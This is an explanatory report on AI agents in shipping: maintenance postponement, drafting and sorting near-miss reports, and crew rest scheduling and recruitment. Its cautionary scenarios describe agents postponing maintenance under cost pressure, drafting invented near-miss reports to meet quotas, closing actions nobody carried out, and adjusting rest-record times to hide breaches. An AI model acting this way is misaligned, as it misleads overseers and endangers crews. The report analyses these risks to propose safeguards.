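Even an accurate prediction tool produces many false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a planned maintenance system covers 1,000 items, of which 20 are faulty. A tool that flags 90% of the faulty items and 5% of the sound ones would raise 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
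| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts (27%) point to a real fault. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are 49 sound items for every faulty one. If only 0.5% of items were faulty, about 8% of alerts would be real.

If the tool only advises, this is still a good result, because the crew finds 18 faults by checking 67 items. But nearly three out of four checks find nothing wrong, so the crew may begin to treat alerts the way Viking Sky's engineers treated oil alarms.

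Suppose the agent postpones work on the 933 items without an alert. Each has only about a 0.2% chance of being faulty, so the decision looks safe. It also spares the crew 931 jobs on sound equipment, some of which could have introduced new faults. But work on the two faulty items is also delayed, and their records now include a reason for the delay. Doing the work on schedule might have revealed the faults, although Dali's switchboard inspection shows that this isn't certain. If a company has 50 ships with the same figures, the agent postpones work on 100 faulty items.

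The harm depends on which faulty items the agent postpones. Suppose 50 of each ship's 1,000 items are critical and have faults at the same rate as the rest. Each ship then has one faulty critical item on average, and the tool misses one in ten of these, so the agent postpones work on about five across the 50 ships. A company can avoid this by excluding critical equipment from automatic postponement, and the agent can still handle the other 95% of the list. The company could also limit how many jobs an agent may postpone without a person's approval.

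If a more sensitive version of the tool caught 95% of faults and raised false alarms on 15% of sound items, it would miss one fault instead of two. But the crew would have to check 166 alerts, of which only 19 would be real.

The calculation also assumes that the tool detects every kind of fault equally well, but real tools detect some kinds well and miss others entirely. The chance of detecting the Dali's loose wire was close to zero, however good the average detection rate. If an item has no sensor, the lack of an alert tells us nothing about its condition, so an agent should not postpone work on it for that reason.

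### Results at sea so far

To repeat this calculation, a company would need to know the detection and false alarm rates for its own equipment. Suppliers rarely publish enough information to do this. For example, Wärtsilä's figure of 25% less unscheduled maintenance does not show how many faults its system missed, how many alerts were false or how much scheduled work customers stopped doing.

A drop in unscheduled work can also be misleading. If a tool prompts crews to replace parts early, breakdowns fall but total work rises. If it postpones overhauls, the effects may take years to appear. A fair trial would compare similar ships with and without the tool, count both scheduled and unscheduled work, and record what engineers found whenever they opened a machine.

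### Why are ports detaining more ships?

The maintenance that AI agents would take over is often already poor. Machinery damage or failure accounted for 1,860 shipping incidents in 2024, well over half of the total, according to figures from the insurer Allianz that ABS cites.

ABS gives the often-quoted figures of 725 "maintenance detentions" under the Tokyo MOU in 2022 and 1,334 in 2023. But 1,334 is the number of ships detained for any reason, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Tokyo MOU 30,887 inspections in 2023, 1,334 detained*, and the 2022 figure is probably also a total. If so, detentions of all kinds nearly doubled, and the figures do not show how many were due to maintenance.

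Maintenance, however, was behind 75% of the deficiencies serious enough for detention in 2024, according to Lloyd's List's *Pandemic may have made the fleet worse, says Tokyo MOU*. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2023* also links the higher detention rate to insufficient maintenance and describes the growing number of under-performing ships as an after-effect of the pandemic.

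Some of the rise in detentions came from closer inspection. In its report for 2022, the Tokyo MOU said that inspectors had begun paying more attention to planned maintenance after a series of engine and power failures, and that detentions for ISM failures had risen significantly as a result. So the number of badly maintained ships probably grew more slowly than the number of detentions.

The detention rate has since fallen, from 4.3% in 2023 to about 3.5% in 2025. Inspectors detained 1,255 ships in 2025 during a record 35,546 inspections, according to LMITAC's *PSC detentions* (2026). The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* notes that the rate is still above its pre-pandemic level. In October 2025 the Tokyo MOU's members adopted guidelines for more thorough inspections of machinery and maintenance, ahead of the global guidance IMO is preparing.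 Maintenance was still among the main reasons for detention worldwide in early 2026, according to DNV's *Port State Control* (2026).

These figures don't show whether AI was involved, but they do illustrate the value of inspecting the machinery itself. An agent can keep a PMS free of overdue jobs even when nobody has done the maintenance.

### People also sign for work they have not done

It is fairer to compare an AI agent with real engineers than with a perfect one. Dali's crews relied on the wrong fuel pump for months because the alternative meant days of cleaning. On Viking Sky, someone marked the oil check complete although nobody had added oil. Engineers are often short of time, and their managers may have a financial reason to delay maintenance. An agent does not get tired, and it can check every record against every other one. On both ships, a tool that only compared records might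 have prompted a useful question before the accident.

This is a good argument for using agents to check records, but a weaker one for letting them postpone work, because an agent relies on the false entries. Suppose an engineer signed for the fuel pump's 8,000-hour overhaul without doing it. At 15,500 hours, the record shows that the pump was overhauled 7,500 hours ago and has run well since, so the agent concludes that a short delay is safe. The pump has really gone 15,500 hours without an overhaul. The same record would mislead a new chief engineer, who could, however, also go and listen to the pump.

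An agent is also subject to commercial pressure. If a company instructs it to reduce maintenance costs, or judges it by how few jobs are overdue, it will tend to find reasons to postpone work.

If an agent wrongly flags a discrepancy, an engineer loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly postpones a job, the mistake may stay hidden until the machine fails. The evidence from Dali and Viking Sky suggests that companies should begin with agents that look for contradictions, such as generators that run while their fuel pumps are idle, or an oil check that someone completed without adding oil.

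## What happens to safety reporting when an AI agent writes or sorts the reports?

An agent that checks a ship's records for contradictions can only use what people have written down. Much of what crews know about danger reaches the office through near-miss reports, which the ISM Code requires. Suppliers now sell AI agents that can draft these reports, and researchers have tested language models on sorting them and identifying what caused each event.

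### From a bumped switch to a fleet-wide change

SafeMTS, a US government program, confidentially collects near-miss reports from shipping companies so that the whole industry can learn from them. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Applying Large Language Models to Maritime Near-Miss Safety Data Analysis* (2025) includes a sample report from a tug joined to a barge. Someone moving a chair on the bridge bumped a switch that closed three watertight doors in the engine spaces. A local alarm and a 20-second delay warned the people nearby, but the doors severed two electrical extension cords. The bridge panel had no alarm, so the people there didn't know the doors had closed until someone from below told them.

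Before other ships can benefit, the event has to pass through six steps:

1. Noticing. A crew member has to see the severed cords as a warning and not just a nuisance.
2. Reporting. The crew member has to describe what happened. If the report mentions only two damaged cords, the office will never hear about the switch.
3. Classification. Someone ashore decides what kind of event it was and how bad it could have been, for example if a person had been standing in a doorway.
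4. Root cause. The Company asks why a chair could close the doors. "The switch had no guard" is a more useful answer than "the crew member was clumsy", because the Company can fit a guard.
5. Corrective action. The crew put a temporary cover over the switch and planned a permanent one. Other ships with the same panel need one too.
6. Closure. Somebody checks that the covers are in place, tells the reporter and closes the report.

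### Why near misses go unreported

Hasanspahić, Frančić and colleagues surveyed 223 seafarers for *Near-miss Reporting as Seen from Seafarers' Perspective* (2021). They found that 95.5% thought crews should report near misses, but only 38.5% reported every one they saw. Just 22% could give an acceptable definition of a near miss, so some of the others probably fail to recognize near misses when they happen.

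Complicated forms do not seem to be the main obstacle to reporting. About 58% of respondents rated their ship's form simple or very simple, and 13% found it difficult. Few admitted to fear either. 12% thought a report might get someone into trouble, and 9% expected blame. But the researchers reached respondents through crewing agencies, which place seafarers on ships, so people with something to fear may have stayed away.

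Some of those people report to confidential schemes. CHIRP Maritime, run by a British charity, received 330 reports in 2025, according to its *Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026). One crew reported cockroaches in their food and bedding, and said the master had threatened them to keep them quiet. Port inspectors had twice overlooked the problem. After CHIRP contacted the flag state, the company had the ship fumigated, but some of the crew were reportedly asleep in their cabins when the work began. CHIRP's total doesn't measure how much goes unreported, because nobody knows how many events there were.

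Captain James Foong, a serving master and safety auditor, writes in the same digest that seafarers hold back because they fear blame, are tired of paperwork and doubt that a report will change anything. Foong singles out safety notices that threaten disciplinary action. Crews still comply on paper, but the office stops hearing about problems. New systems add to the load, and gCaptain's *Inmarsat Maritime Safety Report warns* describes an information overload among seafarers that comes partly from new reporting requirements.

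Some companies also set each ship a minimum number of reports per month. In *Reporting Hazardous Occurrences at Sea from the Aspect of Maritime Professionals*, Kristić, Hasanspahić and Biočić (2025) asked 102 active seafarers, a third of them masters, about their own reporting. Of these, 53% had at least occasionally made up near-miss reports to meet a company requirement, and 46% preferred to report harmless events to avoid problems with the office. About one in six would not commit to reporting a serious near miss if the office would never find out about it. The sample is small, but the true figures could be higher because people are often reluctant to admit to false safety reports.

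The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of safety. As *Can Survey Measures Predict Key Performance Indicators of Safety?* points out, more reports may mean that a ship is more dangerous or its crew more alert and willing to report. The total also depends on how reports are classified. Marine incident reports in Australia fell from 5,639 in 2024 to 4,174 in 2025, mainly because the regulator changed how it classified defect reports, according to IIMS's *AMSA reveals 4,174 marine incidents in 2025*.

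### When an agent writes the report

An agent could make reporting easier by letting a deckhand describe an incident with closing doors aloud in Tagalog and producing an English draft within seconds. But most seafarers already find the form simple, so the larger gain may come from asking follow-up questions while the event is still fresh. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics suggests that when a crew member reports an equipment failure, an app could ask whether the equipment has a maintenance plan and whether the crew followed it. The answers would show whether the Company should revise the plan, find out why the crew didn't follow it, or write one. An agent could also ask what might have happened if nobody had caught the problem, which only 14% of the SafeMTS records covered.

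If the Company keeps its monthly minimum for near-miss reports, the agent will also make false reports easier to write. An officer who needs two more by Friday could ask the agent for two plausible near misses, which might read better than real ones. In *AI Automation in Shipping*, a thread on a gCaptain forum, one poster hints at already using a chatbot for this paperwork and is content to let colleagues believe "I'm just really good at writing up near miss reports". This is a single anecdote, and nothing in it suggests the reports were false. Still, a Company would be wise to drop its quota before it introduces the agent.

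Agents also tidy up what people tell them. Suppose the deckhand says, "I shoved the chair and I think it caught the switch, or maybe Marco's elbow did." The agent might write, "A chair accidentally activated the door switch during repositioning." This is easier to read, but it leaves out the deckhand's doubt and any mention of Marco, so nobody ashore will think to interview him.

A model may also fill in boxes on a form that should stay empty. Direct tests of machine-written first reports are hard to find, but a study of aviation reports gives some idea of how far a model can stray from a text. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) had a small model extract safety information from 300 US air accident narratives and quote the passage supporting each item. Even when the prompt included four worked examples, only 54% to 59%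 of the quotations appeared word for word in the narrative. Much larger models should do better, but an agent running offline on a ship may not have access to one.

### Sorting 500 reports

Suppose a Company receives 500 near-miss reports a year, of which 10 are serious. An agent sends the reports it classifies as serious to the DPA the same day and puts the rest in a monthly summary. It has a 95% chance of classifying each serious report correctly.

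The chance that it catches all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. So it has about a 40% chance of missing at least one in a year, even though it misses only one every two years on average.

| Chance of catching each serious report | Chance of missing at least one in a year | Chance of missing at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% |
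| 99.5% | 5% | 22% |

The calculation treats reports as independent. In practice, misses may cluster, for example if one ship always writes very short reports. More years would then pass without a miss, but the Company could miss several serious reports in a bad year.

A human reader would miss some serious reports too. But if a superintendent read everything the agent had put aside and caught 90% of the serious reports among it, only 0.5% of serious reports would slip past both, and the chance of missing at least one in a year would fall to 5%. This works only if the superintendent reads carefully and does not rely on the same thin descriptions that misled the agent. At 500 reports a year, there would be about ten to read each week. SafeMTS's experts took an average of 20 minutes to review and correct all 24 data fields in a report, so ten would take them a little over three hours. A Company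 of this size has little reason to leave any report unread, and it can use the agent to decide which ones people read first.

Larger organizations cannot read every report so easily. The closest test of automated sorting comes from hospitals. In *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026) used 101,239 reports from a Canadian hospital group, 1% of them serious. They trained models on four-fifths of the reports and tested them on the other 20,000 or so. The best model placed 77% of the serious reports in its top 200. Ordering the reports by the severity ratings that staff had given their own reports placed only 21% of the serious ones in the top 200.

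That model was trained to rank reports by severity. A similar model trained to sort them into categories placed 63% of the serious ones in the first 200. Ranking also suits the work better because reviewers can continue down the list for as long as they have time. But the researchers counted every report that hospital staff had not escalated as not serious, so if staff missed a serious report, the model was scored as correct for missing it too. A shipping company with ten serious reports a year would also have far fewer examples to train a model on.

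### How well do models find causes?

The most relevant maritime evidence comes from the SafeMTS study, in which the Bureau's team used language models to process 19,161 near-miss and hazard reports that eight companies had recorded between 2020 and 2024. Experts labeled a random 200 of them by hand for comparison. In an early test, a small model chose from a list of permitted causes, and in 46% to 53% of records it named at least one that the expert had also chosen. Merging the 23 causes into 11 groups, adding worked examples and switching to a much larger model raised the figure to between 83% and 94%.

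This measure is lenient. If the expert lists three causes and the model finds one of them and adds a wrong one, the record still counts as a match. The merging also lost information by putting carelessness, complacency, distraction and fatigue into a single group called "Mental Lapse", although a Company can address fatigue by changing its manning and schedules. Investigators already have trouble detecting fatigue. *Seafarer fatigue*, a review of the research, cites a study of marine casualty reports in which only 29 (5.6%) mentioned it.

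The model's answer for the closing doors shows how standard causes can mislead. It listed "Poor/Bad Design" for the missing alarm on the bridge but "Carelessness" for the bumped switch. The crew treated the switch as a design problem and put a cover on it. A Company that counted the labels without reading the reports might send its ships a reminder to be careful.

The model also named a cause for almost every record, whereas human reviewers had done so for about 2% in an earlier phase. This made it possible to compare causes across eight companies, but many descriptions had little detail, and a model choosing from a list can pick a cause even when the text barely supports one. The model assigned "Procedural Issue" to 10,093 events, more than half of the total.

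Studies of formal accident reports show similar strengths and weaknesses. *Enhanced human factor and causation analysis in maritime accidents* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to go through 682 reports from eight agencies and found communication breakdowns in 224 of them, which would take people a long time by hand. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested a model on 13,329 reports from South Korea's maritime tribunal. The model chose the right broad group of causes 77% of the time but did much worse on 24 detailed causes, scoring 0.46 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong answers and omissions. Giving it similar past cases raised the score only to 0.49. The reference labels came from automatic keyword rules, so these figures do not measure agreement with human experts.

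In one Korean case, an explosion occurred on a ship with a drunk crew member. Given only the description, the model attributed the explosion to alcohol vapor. After it received the past cases, it correctly identified propane gas as the cause. The first answer would be easy to believe, and in a near miss there may be no tribunal to correct it.

In aviation research, how well models appear to read accident reports depends heavily on the measure used. Nanyonga and colleagues describe an earlier study of US air accident reports in which about 95% of the causes that models listed were correct, but that figure doesn't account for causes the models missed. On a measure that does, Nanyonga's small model scored 32% for identifying concepts such as hazards and human factors, and at most 7% for identifying which led to which. A larger model scored 51% and 35% on a subset of 35 narratives.

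Expert reviewers have also found invented content in AI analyses of incidents. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues, 2026), five medical physicists judged four models' analyses of 19 radiotherapy incidents. Depending on the model, 11% to 61% of the analyses contained something fabricated, irrelevant or inaccurate. However, the physicists accepted 92% of the causes that the best model listed, including some that the official analysis had left out.

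Human experts don't always agree. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026), two people labeling parts of workplace accident reports reached a kappa of 0.83 to 0.91. In *Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025), two leading models reached 0.78 and 0.81 against experts on 50 road crash reports. The tasks differ, but these scores suggest that models can come close to human agreement on simple classification. The four models in the road crash study also agreed with each other 94.3% of the time on average, so a second model may repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

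Newer models would probably score higher than most of those in these studies, but no model can reliably infer a cause that the report leaves out.

### Corrective action and closure

Once the Company has settled on a cause, an agent can do a lot of useful follow-up. It could search the fleet's equipment lists for the same door panel, ask each ship whether its switch has a cover, and remind those that don't reply. It could also tell the deckhand what came of the report. Foong argues that crews lose motivation when their reports get no response, so this feedback may do more for reporting than an easier form.

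The danger is that the agent closes actions that nobody has carried out. If it has to keep the number of open actions low, the quickest way to close almost any report is to record "crew reminded to take care". A reply of "cover fitted" is also enough to close an action, even if nobody has fitted the cover. In CHIRP's fumigation case, which involved no AI, the company had a written procedure with precautions, but the crew's account and video evidence showed that nobody had followed them. For the door switch, someone who did not fit the cover could push a chair against it and record the result. The agent can ask for this test on every ship, but it should not close the action for twenty ships because one has replied.

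### The first account as evidence

Near misses rarely get a full investigation, so the first report may be the only written account. It can become important months later if a similar event ends in an accident. For example, after the Dali struck the bridge in Baltimore, investigators found an email in which a former chief engineer had mentioned the ship's unsuitable fuel pump arrangement.

Early accounts are valuable partly because, as the Bureau of Transportation Statistics notes, recording human factors at or near the time of an event reduces hindsight bias. A polished draft from an agent can undo some of that benefit. In experiments that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and others have run since the 1970s, people who received misleading information about an event they had seen often remembered the false detail as part of what they saw. If the agent wrongly writes that the chair hit the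 switch, a deckhand who reads and approves the draft may later sincerely tell an investigator the same thing.

If the software kept only the final text, the investigator can check the time, the place and perhaps the door movements against other records. But the investigator will not be able to tell, even by running the agent again, whether the deckhand or the agent chose the word "accidentally", or what the deckhand was unsure about.

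A better system would keep the person's recording or typed text in its original language, along with the agent's questions, each draft, the person's changes and the model version. But a voice recording identifies the speaker, and CHIRP has found that not all seafarers trust others to protect their identity. SafeMTS can promise confidentiality because a US law protects its data, but a Company's own reporting system may have no such protection. Keeping these records could therefore lead to fewer reports.

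One compromise is for the DPA to hold the originals where line managers cannot open them, and to delete them after a fixed period. The Company could also ask witnesses for a few sentences in their own words before the agent asks or suggests anything, and store those sentences unedited at the top of the report.

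## What may an AI agent decide about crews and their rest?

Some crews falsify records of their working hours as well as near-miss reports. Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues (2024) found in *Quantifying an Inconvenient Truth* that almost two-thirds of surveyed seafarers sometimes change their own records. An agent that plans crews relies on those records, and its choices affect who gets a job and who is awake on the bridge.

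### The rules on crews and rest

A ship's flag administration issues a minimum safe manning document, which lists the smallest crew allowed to sail, by rank. IMO's *Principles of Minimum Safe Manning* base that number on the qualified and experienced people a ship needs to protect itself, its crew and the sea. For Kairit, a 90-meter cargo ship registered in Malta, the minimum was eight people, including only two deck officers, the master and the chief officer. A company may need more people than the minimum for the work it plans.

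The company's crewing department then fills each position with someone who holds the right certificates, and finds a relief, or replacement, before that person's contract ends. Medical certificates last at most two years. If a certificate expires at sea, it stays valid until the next port where the seafarer can get a new one, for up to three months. Seafarers are entitled to go home at the company's expense after a period on board that must be shorter than 12 months.

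Two treaties limit their hours. The International Labour Organization's Maritime Labour Convention (MLC), in the text published as *MLC 2006 as amended*, gives each flag state a choice:

- at most 14 hours of work in any 24 hours and 72 in any seven days, or
- at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 in any seven days.

STCW, IMO's convention on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping, sets only minimum hours of rest. Under both treaties, a day's rest may be split into no more than two periods, one of them at least six hours long. The master can suspend these limits in an emergency but must afterwards give seafarers time to make up the rest they missed.

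The MLC lets flag states either limit work to 72 hours a week or require at least 77 hours of rest. The rest requirement allows up to 91 hours of work a week, 19 more than the work limit. Most flag states use the rest requirement, according to the seafarers whom Bhatia and colleagues surveyed.

### Six hours on, six hours off

On a ship with two watchkeeping officers, each often works six hours and then rests for six. That gives 12 hours of rest a day, or 84 a week, seven more than the minimum. If the office asks a scheduling agent to find time for extra paperwork, the agent can add an hour of work every day and still comply:

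| | Six on, six off | With an extra hour of work a day | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest in a week | 84 hours | 77 hours | At least 77 |
| Rest in a day | 12 hours | 11 hours | At least 10 |
| Longest rest period | 6 hours | 6 hours | At least 6 |
| Work in a week | 84 hours | 91 hours | None under the rest version |

The extra hour has to come out of the same rest period every day. If the agent took half an hour from each, the longest period would be five and a half hours and the schedule would break the rule, even though the total rest would be the same. Software is good at finding arrangements like this.

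The officer gets no more than six hours off at a time in either schedule, and has to hand over the watch, eat, wash and fall asleep within those hours. Skuld's *Hours of work and rest*, guidance from a marine insurer, warns that working "sixes" may only "in theory" appear to meet the STCW limits. Bhatia and colleagues cite a study submitted to IMO in 2015, which found that ships on this pattern could not provide the required six-hour rest. They also cite Project HORIZON, an EU-funded experiment in which half of the watchkeepers on six-on, six-off had slept on the bridge. A flag state that uses the 72-hour limit rules the pattern out, unless it has authorized an exception.

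### Asleep with compliant records

The cargo ship Kairit left Mukran in Germany at 22:00 on 12 October 2024. The chief officer took over from the master at midnight for a seven-hour watch. At about 05:40, in a traffic lane between Sweden and Denmark, he sent the lookout on a safety round, sat down in the bridge chair and fell asleep. Swedish and Danish traffic services tried for more than half an hour to reach the ship. When the master came up at about 06:50, Kairit was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish shore. The bridge watch alarm was off, and neither officer could remember whether anyone had switched it on.

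Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit reports in *MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* (2025) that the chief officer's rest records met the STCW requirements. The investigators could neither prove fatigue nor rule it out, because nobody knew how well he had slept. The company had no reliable way of checking, and no rule required it to have one.

They did work out that he had probably been awake from about 07:00 until 22:00, while the crew loaded cargo and prepared to sail, and had then rested for two hours. If he had been working throughout, he would have had only two hours of rest instead of ten in the 24 hours to the end of his watch. The records may still have been right, since a person can be awake and off duty. But an agent that compared them with the cargo log would have had good reason to ask whether he had been working.

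The investigators named his work schedule and the size of the crew as contributory factors. Kairit had only eight cabins, so the company could not have added a ninth person even if an AI agent had found another officer.

The master of the cruise vessel Fiordland Navigator almost certainly fell asleep at the helm in New Zealand in January 2024, and the vessel ran aground with 66 people on board. *Fatigue led to cruise vessel impacting Doubtful Sound mountainside*, from the country's accident investigator, TAIC, reports that the operator's safety system did not monitor actual rest hours. The cargo ship BBC Marmara ran onto an island in the Little Minch while its chart alarm was sounding and the officer, who had been drinking, was asleep. *Grounding of BBC Marmara*, in Marine Industry News, reports that the crew had "systematically falsified" records, including hours of rest, to satisfy auditors.

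### What a fatigue model adds

The legal limits count an hour of rest the same at midnight as at noon. AMSA's *Maritime safety and fatigue* cautions that seafarers may still become fatigued when the limits are applied. Fatigue models estimate how sleepy a person is likely to be at a given time. Many build on the two-process model that the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982.

The first process is sleep pressure, which runs from 0 to 1. While a person is awake, it approaches 1 exponentially with a time constant of about 18.2 hours. During sleep, it decays toward 0 with a time constant of about 4.2 hours. For someone who regularly sleeps eight hours a night, it is 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime. The second process is the body clock, which makes people sleepiest in the last hours of the night, however long they have been awake.

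If Kairit's chief officer woke at 07:00 after a normal night's sleep, his sleep pressure would have been 0.60 by 22:00. Two full hours of sleep, which the investigators thought improbable, would have lowered it to 0.37, and it would have risen to 0.54 by the time he sat down at 05:40. If he lay awake instead, it would have reached 0.74 by then, well above the level at which he would normally go to bed. Either way, he was on watch at the worst time for his body clock, and his rest record would look the same.

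A scheduler with such a model could have flagged the watch before the ship sailed. It could also distinguish between two officers on six-on, six-off watches. The one who rests from midnight to 06:00 will probably sleep better than the one who rests from 06:00 to noon, though both get 84 hours of rest a week.

Fatigue models describe an average person and are based largely on laboratory studies and work ashore. They do not account for a noisy cabin or a rolling ship. A company might treat a good score as permission to add work. It is safer if the model can reject schedules that meet the legal limits but cannot approve schedules that break them.

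### How often seafarers change the records

*A culture of adjustment* (2020), one of two studies of rest records by the World Maritime University in Malmö, draws on interviews with seafarers, port inspectors and people in the industry. The university's *WMU Culture of Adjustment Report Furthers Discussions on Seafarer Work Hours Compliance* summarizes the finding that seafarers under-report their work hours to protect their ships and their jobs.

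In the 2024 study, Bhatia and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They ran an anonymous online survey in six languages from June to December 2022, which 51 organizations helped to publicize. Of the 9,214 people who opened the questionnaire, 6,304 gave usable answers. The researchers asked about "adjustment" rather than falsification to keep the wording neutral, but in their report they defined adjustment as intentionally concealing a breach of the rules.

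Of the respondents, 88.3% exceeded the limits at least once a month and 16.5% more than ten times. Most (64.3%) said they sometimes adjusted the record afterwards, while 31.6% said they did not. Most of the rest said somebody else, such as a superior, did it for them. Respondents thought people mainly did this to avoid findings at inspections (80.2%) and problems with the company (75.0%). Only 31.1% thought money was a reason.

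Three-quarters of respondents recorded their hours in dedicated software, and for 93.6% of those, the software warned them when an entry broke the limits. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that in practice the warning helps seafarers see which entries to change, though it could also prompt a company to give people more rest.

Reporting honestly to the office often achieves little. About half of respondents told their company when they had exceeded the limits. When asked what happens next, 60.1% agreed that the company expects the ship to adjust the record, 49.1% that it instructs the ship to do so, and 22.4% that it sends more crew.

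Participation was voluntary, and seafarers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Officers made up 76% of respondents but less than half of the world's seafarers, and deck officers reported the most adjustment, so the figure for all seafarers may be lower. The researchers stress that their sample was more than 16 times the recommended size, but a large sample does not correct for who chooses to answer. Still, a survey of British seafarers in the 2000s found that only 37.3% never under-recorded their hours, and a survey of Latvian junior officers found that only 31% never did.

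### How an agent can hide fatigue

An agent that learns from falsified rest records will treat tired crews as rested. Suppose a company has two ships on the same route, one with a crew of eight and the other with a crew of ten, and asks an agent whether the two extra people are worth their wages. The smaller crew breaks the rest limits every week and alters its records to hide this, while the larger crew rarely breaks them. Both sets of records look clean, so the agent recommends a crew of eight for both ships. A third ship whose crew breaks the limits and records its hours honestly will look like the worst managed of the three.

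An agent told to keep rest records compliant can do damage, because it can remove a breach either by finding the officer more rest, which may mean delaying the ship or paying for another officer, or by changing a recorded time, which costs nothing. It could change times without intending to deceive anyone. For example, it might fill in each day's record from the planned schedule for the officer to confirm, so that the record matches the plan whatever hours the officer worked. It might also respond to an entry of 23:30 that shows a breach by asking the officer, "Did you mean 22:30?"

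The simplest protection is to let the agent read rest records but never write to them. The software should keep an officer's first entry, any later change and the reason for it. The agent can then compare the entries with other records, such as when cargo work stopped, when the pilot boarded and who acknowledged an engine room alarm. The company should judge the agent by how often it gets somebody more rest, not by the number of breaches.

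Stricter recording will not make people less tired if the workload stays the same. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found in 2021 that after the United States made electronic logs compulsory for truck drivers, compliance with driving limits improved, but accidents did not fall and unsafe driving such as speeding increased among small firms. At sea, Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care* quotes the researcher Helen Sampson, who considers fatigue "an intractable problem" despite better monitoring of hours.

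### Choosing a relief officer

Sometimes the best remedy is to send another officer. Suppose the second officer of the ship with the two fuel pumps is due to go home in three weeks. An agent could handle the replacement in five steps:

1. Find the vacancy. The agent compares contract dates with the ship's schedule and picks a port with good flights.
2. Filter. It removes anyone who lacks the right certificates for the rank and type of ship, or whose medical certificate will run out too soon.
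3. Rank. It orders the remaining candidates by experience, past appraisals, travel costs and whatever else the company has given it.
4. Offer. It writes to the first candidate with the dates and the pay.
5. Assign. It prepares the contract, books the flights and tells the master.

Filtering candidates is mostly a matter of checking facts, and ordinary software with fixed rules does it more predictably than a language model. An agent could misread a scanned certificate and wrongly remove a candidate without anyone noticing, because the company would still get a qualified officer and the candidate would never find out.

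An officer who flies overnight and takes the midnight watch on arrival may still have a perfect rest record, because the record begins on board. If no replacement accepts the job, the easiest solution for an agent is to keep asking the current officer to stay another month. Under the Maritime Labour Convention (MLC), seafarers must accept their employment agreements freely and have a chance to seek advice first. A person should handle any request to extend a contract, partly because a tired officer may not feel free to refuse a message from the company that decides on their next job.

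Bias is most likely to enter when an agent ranks applicants. An agent that learns from past hiring will favor people who resemble those the company hired before. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Women made up only 4.5% of respondents in Bhatia and colleagues' survey, so a model trained on shipping records would have few successful women to learn from. Removing gender from the data would not be enough, because a maternity gap in sea service could still indicate it. A company can test for this by giving the agent pairs of applications that differ only in one such detail and comparing the rankings.

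### Blacklists, fees and appeals

The MLC requires states to prohibit recruitment services from using "means, mechanisms or lists" intended to keep seafarers out of jobs for which they are qualified. An agent could produce a blacklist without anyone writing one. If it learns that the company seldom rehired officers who reported their hours honestly or complained about the food, it will rank such officers lower. It is arguable whether this kind of score is "intended" to keep anyone out of a job, but companies should not wait for a court to decide. They can keep complaints, safety reports and rest records out of the ranking data, and check whether people who complained get fewer offers afterwards.

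The Convention also prohibits any statement about the quality of a seafarer's work in their record of employment, so a new employer who sees only that document cannot tell whether the last master was satisfied. An agent that pools appraisals from several companies would undo this protection.

Recruitment services may not charge seafarers for finding them work, directly or indirectly. Seafarers may pay for a national medical certificate, a seafarer's book and a passport, but the shipowner pays for visas. An agent that moved candidates up the list for buying a training course or a premium profile would in effect be charging them a fee. An agent could also help detect such charges by asking each new recruit, in their own language, whether anyone had demanded money.

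Recruitment services must also examine and respond to complaints about their work, and tell the authorities about any they cannot resolve. So when an agent ranks people, the company needs to keep the ranking and the reasons for it, and name someone with the power to change the result. Seafarers can't complain about an agent's role if they don't know it had one, so the offer or rejection should mention it. MacCarthy's *Amendments to the Maritime Labour Convention Adopted* lists further provisions on recruitment services among changes that should take effect in late December 2027.

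### The EU AI Act and seafarers from outside Europe

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks, treats many AI systems used in employment as high-risk. These include systems meant to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor performance, or allocate tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits.

An agent that ranks relief officers is therefore very likely high-risk. A scheduler that gives the night watch to whoever has performed best on past nights probably is too, but one that assigns watches by rank and hours alone probably isn't. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that not every AI system used in employment counts as high-risk.

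Companies have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk rules for employment. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* both give the December 2027 date.

From then on, suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, check the quality of their data, and design them so that people can oversee them. A company that uses such a system must assign oversight to competent people, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it on them. It must also tell candidates when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's part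 in it.

Most seafarers come from outside the EU, but the Act applies to users of AI that are established in the EU, wherever the people they assess are. Kairit's operator was Estonian and its two deck officers were Russian. If a company like that used an agent to choose its officers, the rules would apply. They also cover companies outside the EU when the system's output is used inside it, so they probably cover a crewing agency in Manila that uses AI to rank officers for a Greek ship manager.

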